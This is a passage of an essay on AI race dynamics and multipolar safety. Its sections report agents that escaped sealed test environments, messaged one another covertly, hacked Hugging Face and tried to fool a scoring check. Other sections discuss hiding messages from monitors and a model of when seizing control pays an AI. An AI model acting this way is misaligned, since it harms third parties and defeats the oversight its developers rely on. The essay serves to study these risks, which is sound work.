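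However, it is unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Showing it the consequences of each move raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed.

The human experiment had only two players per race, so it cannot show whether more rivals make people less careful. Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five copies of two small OpenAI models, and found no steady rise in Unsafe choices as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%), much as people do. When the researchers described the company's head as fond of risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading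 (63%) than when last (50%).

A setback in the game also affects only the player who suffers it. The economic models are about a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. People might take that more seriously, or less seriously if they thought of it as somebody else's problem.

### Pauses and appeals in 2026

Two AI developers paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month, according to its *Path to Astra*. AP reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September after further incidents. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

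So a developer with close rivals can pause, at least briefly. But it loses little by pausing for two weeks when even the best model usually stays on top for seven, and by mid-November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new flagship models. Both companies paused after their own systems caused trouble, which threatened their reputations and could have brought lawsuits. These pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than a pause over a danger mostly to others would be. The number of frontier developers also barely changed during the year, so nobody can tell whether the pauses would have been longer with fewer rivals.

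In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to delay new models if its safety measures were not ready. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone would not help if other companies continued. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. This suggests that Kaplan was too pessimistic, but it supports his view that a lab acting alone cannot achieve most of the benefit.

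Developers also appealed for a common slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

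These appeals fit the economic models well. A company that would lose customers by slowing down alone might sincerely want a rule that slowed everyone. But a company that wanted to keep out new competitors might ask for the same rule, as critics of regulation have warned. The companies' public statements cannot show which motive is stronger. If one of them accepted a rule that made it give up its lead, that would be better evidence.

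Amodei also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such evaluators could help rivals hold back by revealing progress before an AI system is released, but only if the rivals learn what the evaluators find.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its controls work, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, though it leaves open the possibility that the steps could later become law.

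Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by arriving early. The accord could make AI safer if it led companies to spend more on safety, but in his model they would offset part of the gain by going faster. If every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, three racing labs would increase their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace.

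A cut of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement if companies used five times as much of their compute for safety, but the accord does not require them to. It also does not require them to publish their audits, so it may do little to reassure rivals about one another's hidden models. The formulas do not measure how well the auditors and board committees would do their work, and a good auditor might stop a dangerous release that the formulas would miss.

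The signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, which could expose them to accusations of acting as a cartel. Agreeing to slow research is different from agreeing to raise prices, but competitors would still be agreeing to hold back their products. American guidance on joint research and standard-setting calls for weighing the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition, so a pacing agreement would not necessarily be illegal. Even a legal agreement would need outside checks, because a company that secretly sped up while the others kept their word would improve its chance of winning.

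## Whether rival AI systems would restrain one another

Supporters of a multipolar world rely partly on companies policing themselves, but they also expect that if one AI system goes wrong, others that still work properly could help people contain it. How much protection this gives depends on how many systems can fail before nobody can stop the damage, and on whether they tend to fail together.

Take the earlier example of five systems that each have a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real chances. If one failure is enough for a disaster, the risk is 41%. If three must fail, because three sound systems can contain two bad ones, the risk is about 0.9%. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of them fail:

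10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Both figures apply only if the systems fail independently. If the five systems always fail together, the risk is 10% in either case, the same as for a single system. The middle column below shows the results if half of each system's risk comes from a flaw that all five share.

| | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
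| One failure is enough | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Three must fail | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

Correlated failure, in which several systems fail in the same way at once, lowers the risk in the top row because the failures overlap. It raises the risk in the bottom row. If just a tenth of each system's risk is shared, the 0.9% figure rises to 1.6%.

The balance between attack and defence, which Buterin hopes to shift, determines which row applies. The same five systems could be in the bottom row for computer security and the top row for biology. Anyone who counts on rivals to contain one another assumes that the bottom row applies, which is the row where shared flaws cause harm.

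### Three ways for a group to fail

In the example, every disaster begins with a system that fails by itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which are failures that arise between systems even when each one works well alone.

Miscoordination occurs when systems with the same goal get in each other's way. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. Two companies' systems might similarly obstruct each other while fighting off the same attack, for instance if one shut down a server that the other was using to trace the intruder. However,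 the researchers built the clash into the training, and drivers who can talk to each other can agree on a side. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve most such problems, except where there is no time to talk.

Conflict, in the broad sense, means that systems with partly different goals end up with a result that is worse than another they could all have preferred. GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues, had language models share a lake full of fish, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they took too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource alive only 54% of the time. In games like this, agents often respond to one that takes too much by taking more themselves, which brings on the collapse sooner. This is a poor sign for mutual restraint, though the models date from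 2024 or earlier. Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available.

Making every system obey its owner would not prevent such conflicts, because the owners have conflicting interests too.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The clearest example comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted software in 2017 that set prices in response to competitors' prices. Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two competing stations, adoption raised the margin over the wholesale price by 28%. Nobody had to tell the programs to collude, and they may not have exchanged any messages, because a program can learn by trial and error that cutting prices starts a price war and leaving them high does not. The stations chose when to adopt the software, so this was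 not a controlled experiment, but Hammond and colleagues consider it strong evidence. Researchers have also documented collusion between algorithms on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands.

These pricing programs are much simpler than language models, and in 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of only a few studies of collusion among language models. Such collusion matters for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another's work or to find faults in the other model by attacking it, and these checks would fail if the two models cooperated.

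Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that make all three failures more likely. Agents with private information can deceive others, and agents that cannot make believable promises miss agreements that would benefit everyone. Competition can also select for aggressive or deceptive behaviour, as Hendrycks argued. Errors spread through networks, and systems that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. A group may also develop goals or abilities that none of its members has, and an attacker may be able to get around safeguards by combining models that are each safe alone. The five-system example omits these factors, so 0.9% is probably too low even for systems that fail independently.

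### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

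The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used login credentials they had found on the internet, ran code in 41 places in Hugging Face's data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories.

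The agents did very little to restrain one another. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been using the message board for some hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One of them continued anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it". There were a few exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another proposed emailing a researcher from a hijacked account to ask for access to data, and dropped the idea after a third agent objected, but the break-in continued.

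METR also searched about 1,300 records of the agents' work for attempts to alert a human. It found that between three and six agents considered doing so, but none tried. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000. A thousand near-identical agents provided hardly more protection than one would have. The agents also had no obvious way to reach a person, and some reported their concerns to the message board instead.

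The agents shared mistakes as well as habits. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, and they could have submitted it for a perfect score. But they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that the scoring system would check how they got the answer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not set up. The agents corrected some of one another's errors, such as a wrong prediction about when their computers would restart, but a false belief they had all taken from the same paper was much harder to correct.

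All of these agents belonged to OpenAI, so the attack is better evidence of how copies of a model behave together than of how rival systems would. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents based on the two models worked together, but OpenAI had trained both models, and one of its researchers told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

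The way they cooperated also makes it hard to generalise to rivals. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the others. Only a very small share of messages involved an explicit trade. Copies of one model that face the same test and are trying to beat the same scoring system have little to negotiate about. A system built by Google would have less in common with one built by OpenAI, and might seek something in return for its help.

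### Who noticed first

Hugging Face's response gives more support to the case for separate owners. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police, but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, and it connected that activity with the attack the next day.

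OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. So an agent that had alerted a human might have achieved little. Hugging Face had a much stronger reason to act, because the agents were inside its own systems.

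AI helped with the defence. Hugging Face uses language models to sort security warnings, and a pattern they found revealed the break-in. The company then had other AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions to work out what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) reported were Anthropic's. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, because a log of attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim. Hugging Face then switched to Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also credited GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's own account mentions the model only in the later analysis.

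So a model from one company did help against agents from another, and it mattered that Hugging Face had several models to choose from. But people picked GLM-5.2 as a tool, much as they might have picked a different antivirus program, and it did not restrain a rival on its own initiative.

The defenders were also lucky. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so it is hard to say how well the defence would have held against the whole group.

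### Do rival companies' systems fail alike?

The independent column of the table assumes that whether one company's system goes wrong is unrelated to whether the others do. Events in 2026 make this doubtful. Anthropic has reported incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR also notes that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards.

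A likely reason is that the companies train their models in similar ways. A model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to get the reward by whatever means works, a problem called reward hacking. OpenAI's report describes it as common in training and testing. Companies also use some of the same tests. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so any developer that ran the test would give its agents the same incentive to cheat.

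The defences can also fail in the same way. When METR's investigators began to analyse the attack with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's safeguards got in their way until the company switched them off. Hugging Face had the same trouble with Anthropic's model, and might well have had it with OpenAI's public model too. Safeguards that make each model harder to misuse could leave victims of an attack with few capable models to turn to. Hugging Face advised others to have their own model ready in advance, but did not conclude that companies should remove the safeguards.

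Systems that share a weakness will fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at about the same time, such as a new trick that gets past every company's safeguards. The reports from 2026 count incidents but do not measure how often two companies' models fail in the same situation, so nobody can say how much of the risk is shared. Similarities between incidents at different companies suggest that some of it is, and in the bottom row of the table, even a tenth of the risk being shared makes a large difference.

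### Using one system to watch another

If rival AI systems won't monitor one another on their own, people can assign them to do it. The monitoring system then has to recognise bad behaviour and report it honestly.

METR's own investigation illustrates the difficulty. The records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but could not rule it out. A model from a different company would have provided a useful second opinion, because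 it would have had less in common with the agents under review.

Two systems could also hide messages inside ordinary text so that a system monitoring them would not notice, a technique called steganography. Motwani and colleagues had one language model pass a secret to another while an equally capable model read everything they wrote. Hammond and colleagues report that GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B 16%. The much older GPT-2 could not do it. None of the models had been specially trained for this.

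At a 26% success rate, a plan that needed three messages would get all three through less than 2% of the time, if each message's chance were independent. But today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, and in the experiment stronger models did better even though the guard improved along with them. Success also rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the guard lacked. Copies of one model share a great deal of background, so they may understand hints that another company's model would miss. In the Hugging Face attack, agents often seemed to understand one another's messages at once, even when the messages appeared to contain too little information. A guard from the same company may therefore understand the other systems better, but one from a rival has less reason to side with them.

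### A bargain at human expense

Systems with different goals might still cooperate against people. If two AI systems both want more computing power, and people limit how much each can have, both could gain by removing the limits and dividing the computing power. A world with many systems would then give people no more protection than a world with one. Such a bargain might produce a singleton if the systems built a joint successor.

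Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a single system would gain by seizing control. The system earns a reward r in each period that it keeps running. It values a reward one period away at a fraction γ of an immediate one. If it obeys people, there is a chance p in every period that they shut it down for good. If it takes over, it pays a cost C once, misses one period's reward and then runs forever. It gains by taking over if

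γr/(1 − γ) − C > r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, taking over is worth 99r minus the cost, while obeying is worth about 50r. The system therefore gains by taking over unless the cost exceeds about 49 periods of reward. In the model a takeover always succeeds, which overstates how attractive it would be.

Saklakov says that two misaligned systems might cooperate against people or compete with each other, but does not prove a result for that case. A simple extension shows that the result might depend on whether they want the same resources. Both gain from a takeover, just as a single system would, if they want different things and each can have its full reward afterwards. If they want the same resources and must split them equally, each gets only 49.5r, slightly less than the 50.25r from obeying, so neither gains even if they lose nothing in the takeover.

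The result changes if people are more likely to shut the systems down. At a 5% chance of shutdown per period, obeying is worth only 16.8r, much less than half of the spoils. A greater threat of shutdown could therefore lead misaligned systems to work together. But people could also give one system a reason to report the other. If its owner promised to cut its chance of shutdown from 5% back to 1% for reporting the plan, reporting would be worth 50.25r, slightly more than joining the takeover. The system would have to believe the promise, and the owner would have to keep running a system that had considered a takeover.

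Separate owners make such offers more likely, because each stands to gain from evidence that a competitor's system is dangerous. Separate ownership also makes a conspiracy harder to organise, because the systems would have to communicate across company boundaries, and neither could easily check whether the other would keep to the agreement after the takeover. Copies of one model may be able to cooperate without exchanging messages, because each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice. This reasoning gets weaker as systems become less alike, but it would get stronger again if companies trained their models on one another's outputs.

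The petrol stations also had separate owners, and their software still colluded. The higher prices benefited the owners, so they had no reason to object. But if AI systems struck a bargain that took control away from their owners, the owners would have every reason to stop it, as long as they found out in time. Collusion between rival systems is therefore most likely where it makes money for the companies and harms customers or the public. Because the owners profit from this kind of collusion, regulators or other outsiders would have to look for it too.

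Methods that prevent conflict between AI systems can also help them collude. Hammond and colleagues suggest mutual inspection and binding commitments as ways for AI systems to avoid costly conflicts, though most of this research is still theoretical. If it succeeds, two rival systems could use the same methods to hold each other to a plan against people.

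## Whether rivalry between states makes war more likely

Companies that make an agreement about AI can ask a court to enforce it, but no court can compel states, and several states have nuclear weapons.

Rivalry over AI could lead to war in two ways. In a lasting contest, several states have comparable AI for decades, and any crisis between them might escalate into war. In a bid for monopoly, one state seeks a lead that the others could never reverse, and the attempt leads to war. If a lasting contest carried a 0.5% chance of major war each year, and a bid for monopoly carried a single 10% chance but ended wars between states if it succeeded, the contest would be safer for about the first 21 years, but its total risk would reach 22% after 50. Nobody knows the real figures. Still, those who favour many rivals have to explain how states would keep the yearly risk low for a very long time, and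 those who favour a singleton, how the world would reach one without a war.

### The security dilemma and shifting power

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state arms in response, and both end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart, because the same data centre could be used to design medicines or cyberweapons.

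Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states might disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. A secret cyberattack could add to the confusion by leaving one side unaware, as it entered a crisis, that its systems no longer worked. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to discover such mistakes. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions, but a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might automate those decisions anyway. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, known as "dead hand".

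This explains why states arm and why they make mistakes, but not why well-informed states would fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that they fight partly because nobody can enforce their promises. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 40 to each on average, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40.

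Now suppose one of them expects to become helpless in a year. The coming year accounts for 5 of the 100, and all later years for the other 95. If its rival let it have everything for a year and then took the rest, it would get only 5. To do as well as it would by fighting now, it would also need at least 35 of the remaining 95. The rival would promise that much to avoid a war, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise. So the declining state attacks, although both states would have done better if it could have trusted the promise.

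Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more destructive. If a war did 60 units of damage to each side instead of 10, the expected value of fighting would be negative, and the declining state would stay at peace even though it expected to lose almost everything. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power.

The state that expects to decline may also be the leader. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, compares three scenarios and judges that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It finds that a state is relatively more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. That fits Fearon's argument, because a state with the only AGI will lose relative power as soon as a second state builds its own. But a state with a monopoly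 on a powerful technology does not always attack to keep it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from catching up, though some Americans called for a preventive war.

### A government with one year left

A government whose spies report that a rival will probably have a decisive strategic advantage within a year will act on the report only if it believes it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. The RAND study implies that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to them could increase the danger. But leaders who were kept ignorant would also fail to prepare for AI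 that escapes control.

The government then has to ask whether the rival's lead would be decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the rival would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept, which would take a series of difficult technical achievements. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. But Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. However, the government has to act on what it fears, and it cannot test a missile defence that its rival has not built yet.

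Next it would look for a peaceful way out. It could try to catch up, steal the rival's model or negotiate. If none of these seemed likely to work in time, it would have to consider attacking the project. Counting only the worst outcomes, an attack looks better than waiting if

s × d × D > e × N

Here d is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage and use it, D is the harm that would do, and s is the chance that an attack prevents it. The chance that the attack leads to nuclear war is e, and the harm from such a war is N. Suppose the government considers D and N equal and gives an attack a 50% chance of success. It would then accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 15% if it put d at 30%, but only up to 1% if it put d at 2%.

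Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion would make an attack much more likely. A government might also convince itself that e is small because it plans to use only cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Waiting would give the government better evidence about d, but each month would bring the rival closer to finishing and give the rival more time to protect its data centres.

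### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that starts from this temptation and tries to make it predictable. States would deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly, keep dangerous AI and the chips it needs away from terrorists (nonproliferation), and strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI (competitiveness).

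The deterrent, which its proposers call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is a threat to sabotage any project that seems about to upset the balance of power. A state would begin with covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Governments would tell one another in advance what would provoke them, place data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections.

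The name MAIM recalls nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to punish an attack after it happens, but under MAIM a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that a victim might not know whom to blame or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer by pointing to the difference from nuclear deterrence, and argue that fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible.

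Seeing what a rival is doing is a harder problem. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the plan's proposers understate this difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan, and that inspections would improve visibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this reply is circular. A state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections, but its threat is hard to believe until inspections show the state when to act.

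Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that developers will approach this line gradually, with no single step that seems to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, even if no one intended it. Once AI research is fully automated, there might be only days or weeks left to respond.

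Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years, and argue that vague red lines often work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. The comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because a developer could cross a line in AI research without noticing, whereas an attacker who shuts down a power grid knows what it has done.

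Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those within its reach. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved copy. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that, short of nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. These claims are compatible, because an attacker might destroy a few enormous sites and still fail to stop a government that moved the work elsewhere.

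Sabotage that only delays the leader could still matter, but it might not make the contest more stable. If the leader is four months ahead of the attacker and sabotage sets it back by five, the attacker takes the lead and becomes the next target. MIRI also thinks that delay is too weak a threat against a state that expects to win permanent dominance. The attacker would then have to threaten cities, factories or armed forces, which is much more likely to start a war.

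Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states will consider all of this anyway, so agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. They also say that the threat would force a racing state to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. They are probably right that spies and cyber forces would prepare for sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. But this is a better argument for talking about red lines and inspections than for relying on the threat.

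MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Another approach is to make falling behind less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to invest in resilience and in countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons, however the race goes (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). In the earlier example, the declining state has no reason to attack if its defences would still secure it 35 of the remaining 95.

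### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. The case for racing assumes that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But if they do, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

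One argument against racing is that the United States could do it without a serious risk of war in only three ways, each of which undermines the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but its size and electricity use would probably give it away. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Spying adds another problem, because if China can steal the results, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

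The same assumptions make the other dangers worse. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this threshold depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score were 9, the state would need to see at least a 50% chance that its rival would hold back. If it were 12, the state would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

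They also describe a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it races to build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It regards these outcomes as equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then race. If racing also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of racing would rise to 23.5%, and the government would do better to hold back.

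Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. They accept that a country can seek an ordinary technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and they expect outsiders to be able to tell the two apart. MIRI's point about software suggests that outsiders would struggle to do so, because if the best commercial model is also the best at AI research, a rival can't easily distinguish a successful industry from a bid for monopoly. The security dilemma would then remain.

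Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from looser assumptions. They name three risks that a race poses to the United States: China could win, the race could lead to war, or AI could escape everyone's control. Like Kyle Chan, they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that much of the talk of a race comes from the American technology industry. If the United States acts on that talk, China may feel forced to join in.

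### The case for a democratic lead

The main argument for racing is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that a dictatorship might use it to stay in power forever. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would also help with safety, because the United States could use part of it for alignment work at the most dangerous stage and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Mutual restraint offers little protection against a rival that signs an agreement and cheats, unless inspections can catch the cheating.

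Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner did not clearly explain how this would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing more harm than Americans could bear. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

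Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave time for careful testing, but a rival may regard a lead that long as a threat to its survival. A three-month lead would be less alarming but would leave much less time for safety. Offering inspections or shared safety research might make a long lead less threatening, though the rival would still have to trust that the offer would last.

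### Taiwan and the oil embargo on Japan

States that depend on each other's goods have more to lose from war. The political scientist Dale Copeland has argued that this keeps the peace only while they expect trade to continue. A state that expects its supplies to be cut off may prefer to fight while it is still strong.

Taiwan is the most important case. The Chinese government claims the island, and a war there would probably shut down the factories that make most of the world's advanced processors. Both the United States and China would suffer, and China would probably suffer more. This gives China a reason to avoid war, but American export controls weaken it, because the fewer advanced Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it would lose if the factories shut down.

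A blockade of Taiwan could even be used to sabotage American AI. At recent growth rates, a year without new chips would leave the world's AI computing power at 40% of what it would otherwise have been. But like a mineral ban, a blockade would come too late to stop a takeoff that lasted a few months. The dispute over Taiwan is much older than AI, but Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

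The American oil embargo on Japan is the usual historical warning. In July 1941, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, and oil sales soon stopped. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from the United States and had reserves for two years at most. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies before the reserves ran out. In December, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering.

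Chip controls resemble the 1941 American oil embargo on Japan in that they cut off something a rival considers essential and leave it weaker the longer it waits. But a country can keep using the chips it already has, whereas Japan's ships used up its oil. Japan could also pump oil from fields it captured, while an army that captured TSMC's factories would still need Dutch machines, foreign materials and the engineers who know how to run the factories. In 1941, Japan was also already fighting a long war in China, which the United States wanted it to abandon, and neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons.

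Japan also had little to withhold in return, whereas China has minerals. In 2025 the United States and China each found that the other could hurt it, and they agreed on a truce. Mineral controls therefore seem to have restrained the conflict so far, but they also encourage both countries to reduce their dependence on each other, which would leave them with less to lose from a later conflict. The situation would resemble 1941 much more closely if Chinese leaders came to believe that access to chips would soon decide who dominates the world.

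### Acting out the crisis

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers have people and AI models act out the situation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) in which the states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. MIRI describes two other exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both countries' projects, but they continued, and MIRI's essay mentions no game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

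These results suggest that players find both force and sabotage tempting. They are much weaker evidence of how well either would work, because the people who run the game decide what a cyberattack achieves. The players also risk nothing, and MIRI acknowledges that its sample is small.

Rivera and colleagues also tested five language models in the role of states, and all five escalated. Those models are now old, and real leaders would have advisers, allies and voters to consider, so such tests are more useful as a warning about AI advisers than as a forecast of war. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, has argued that AI is poorly suited to tasks that need empathy and an understanding of context. He suggests that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed a rational opponent might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

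### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

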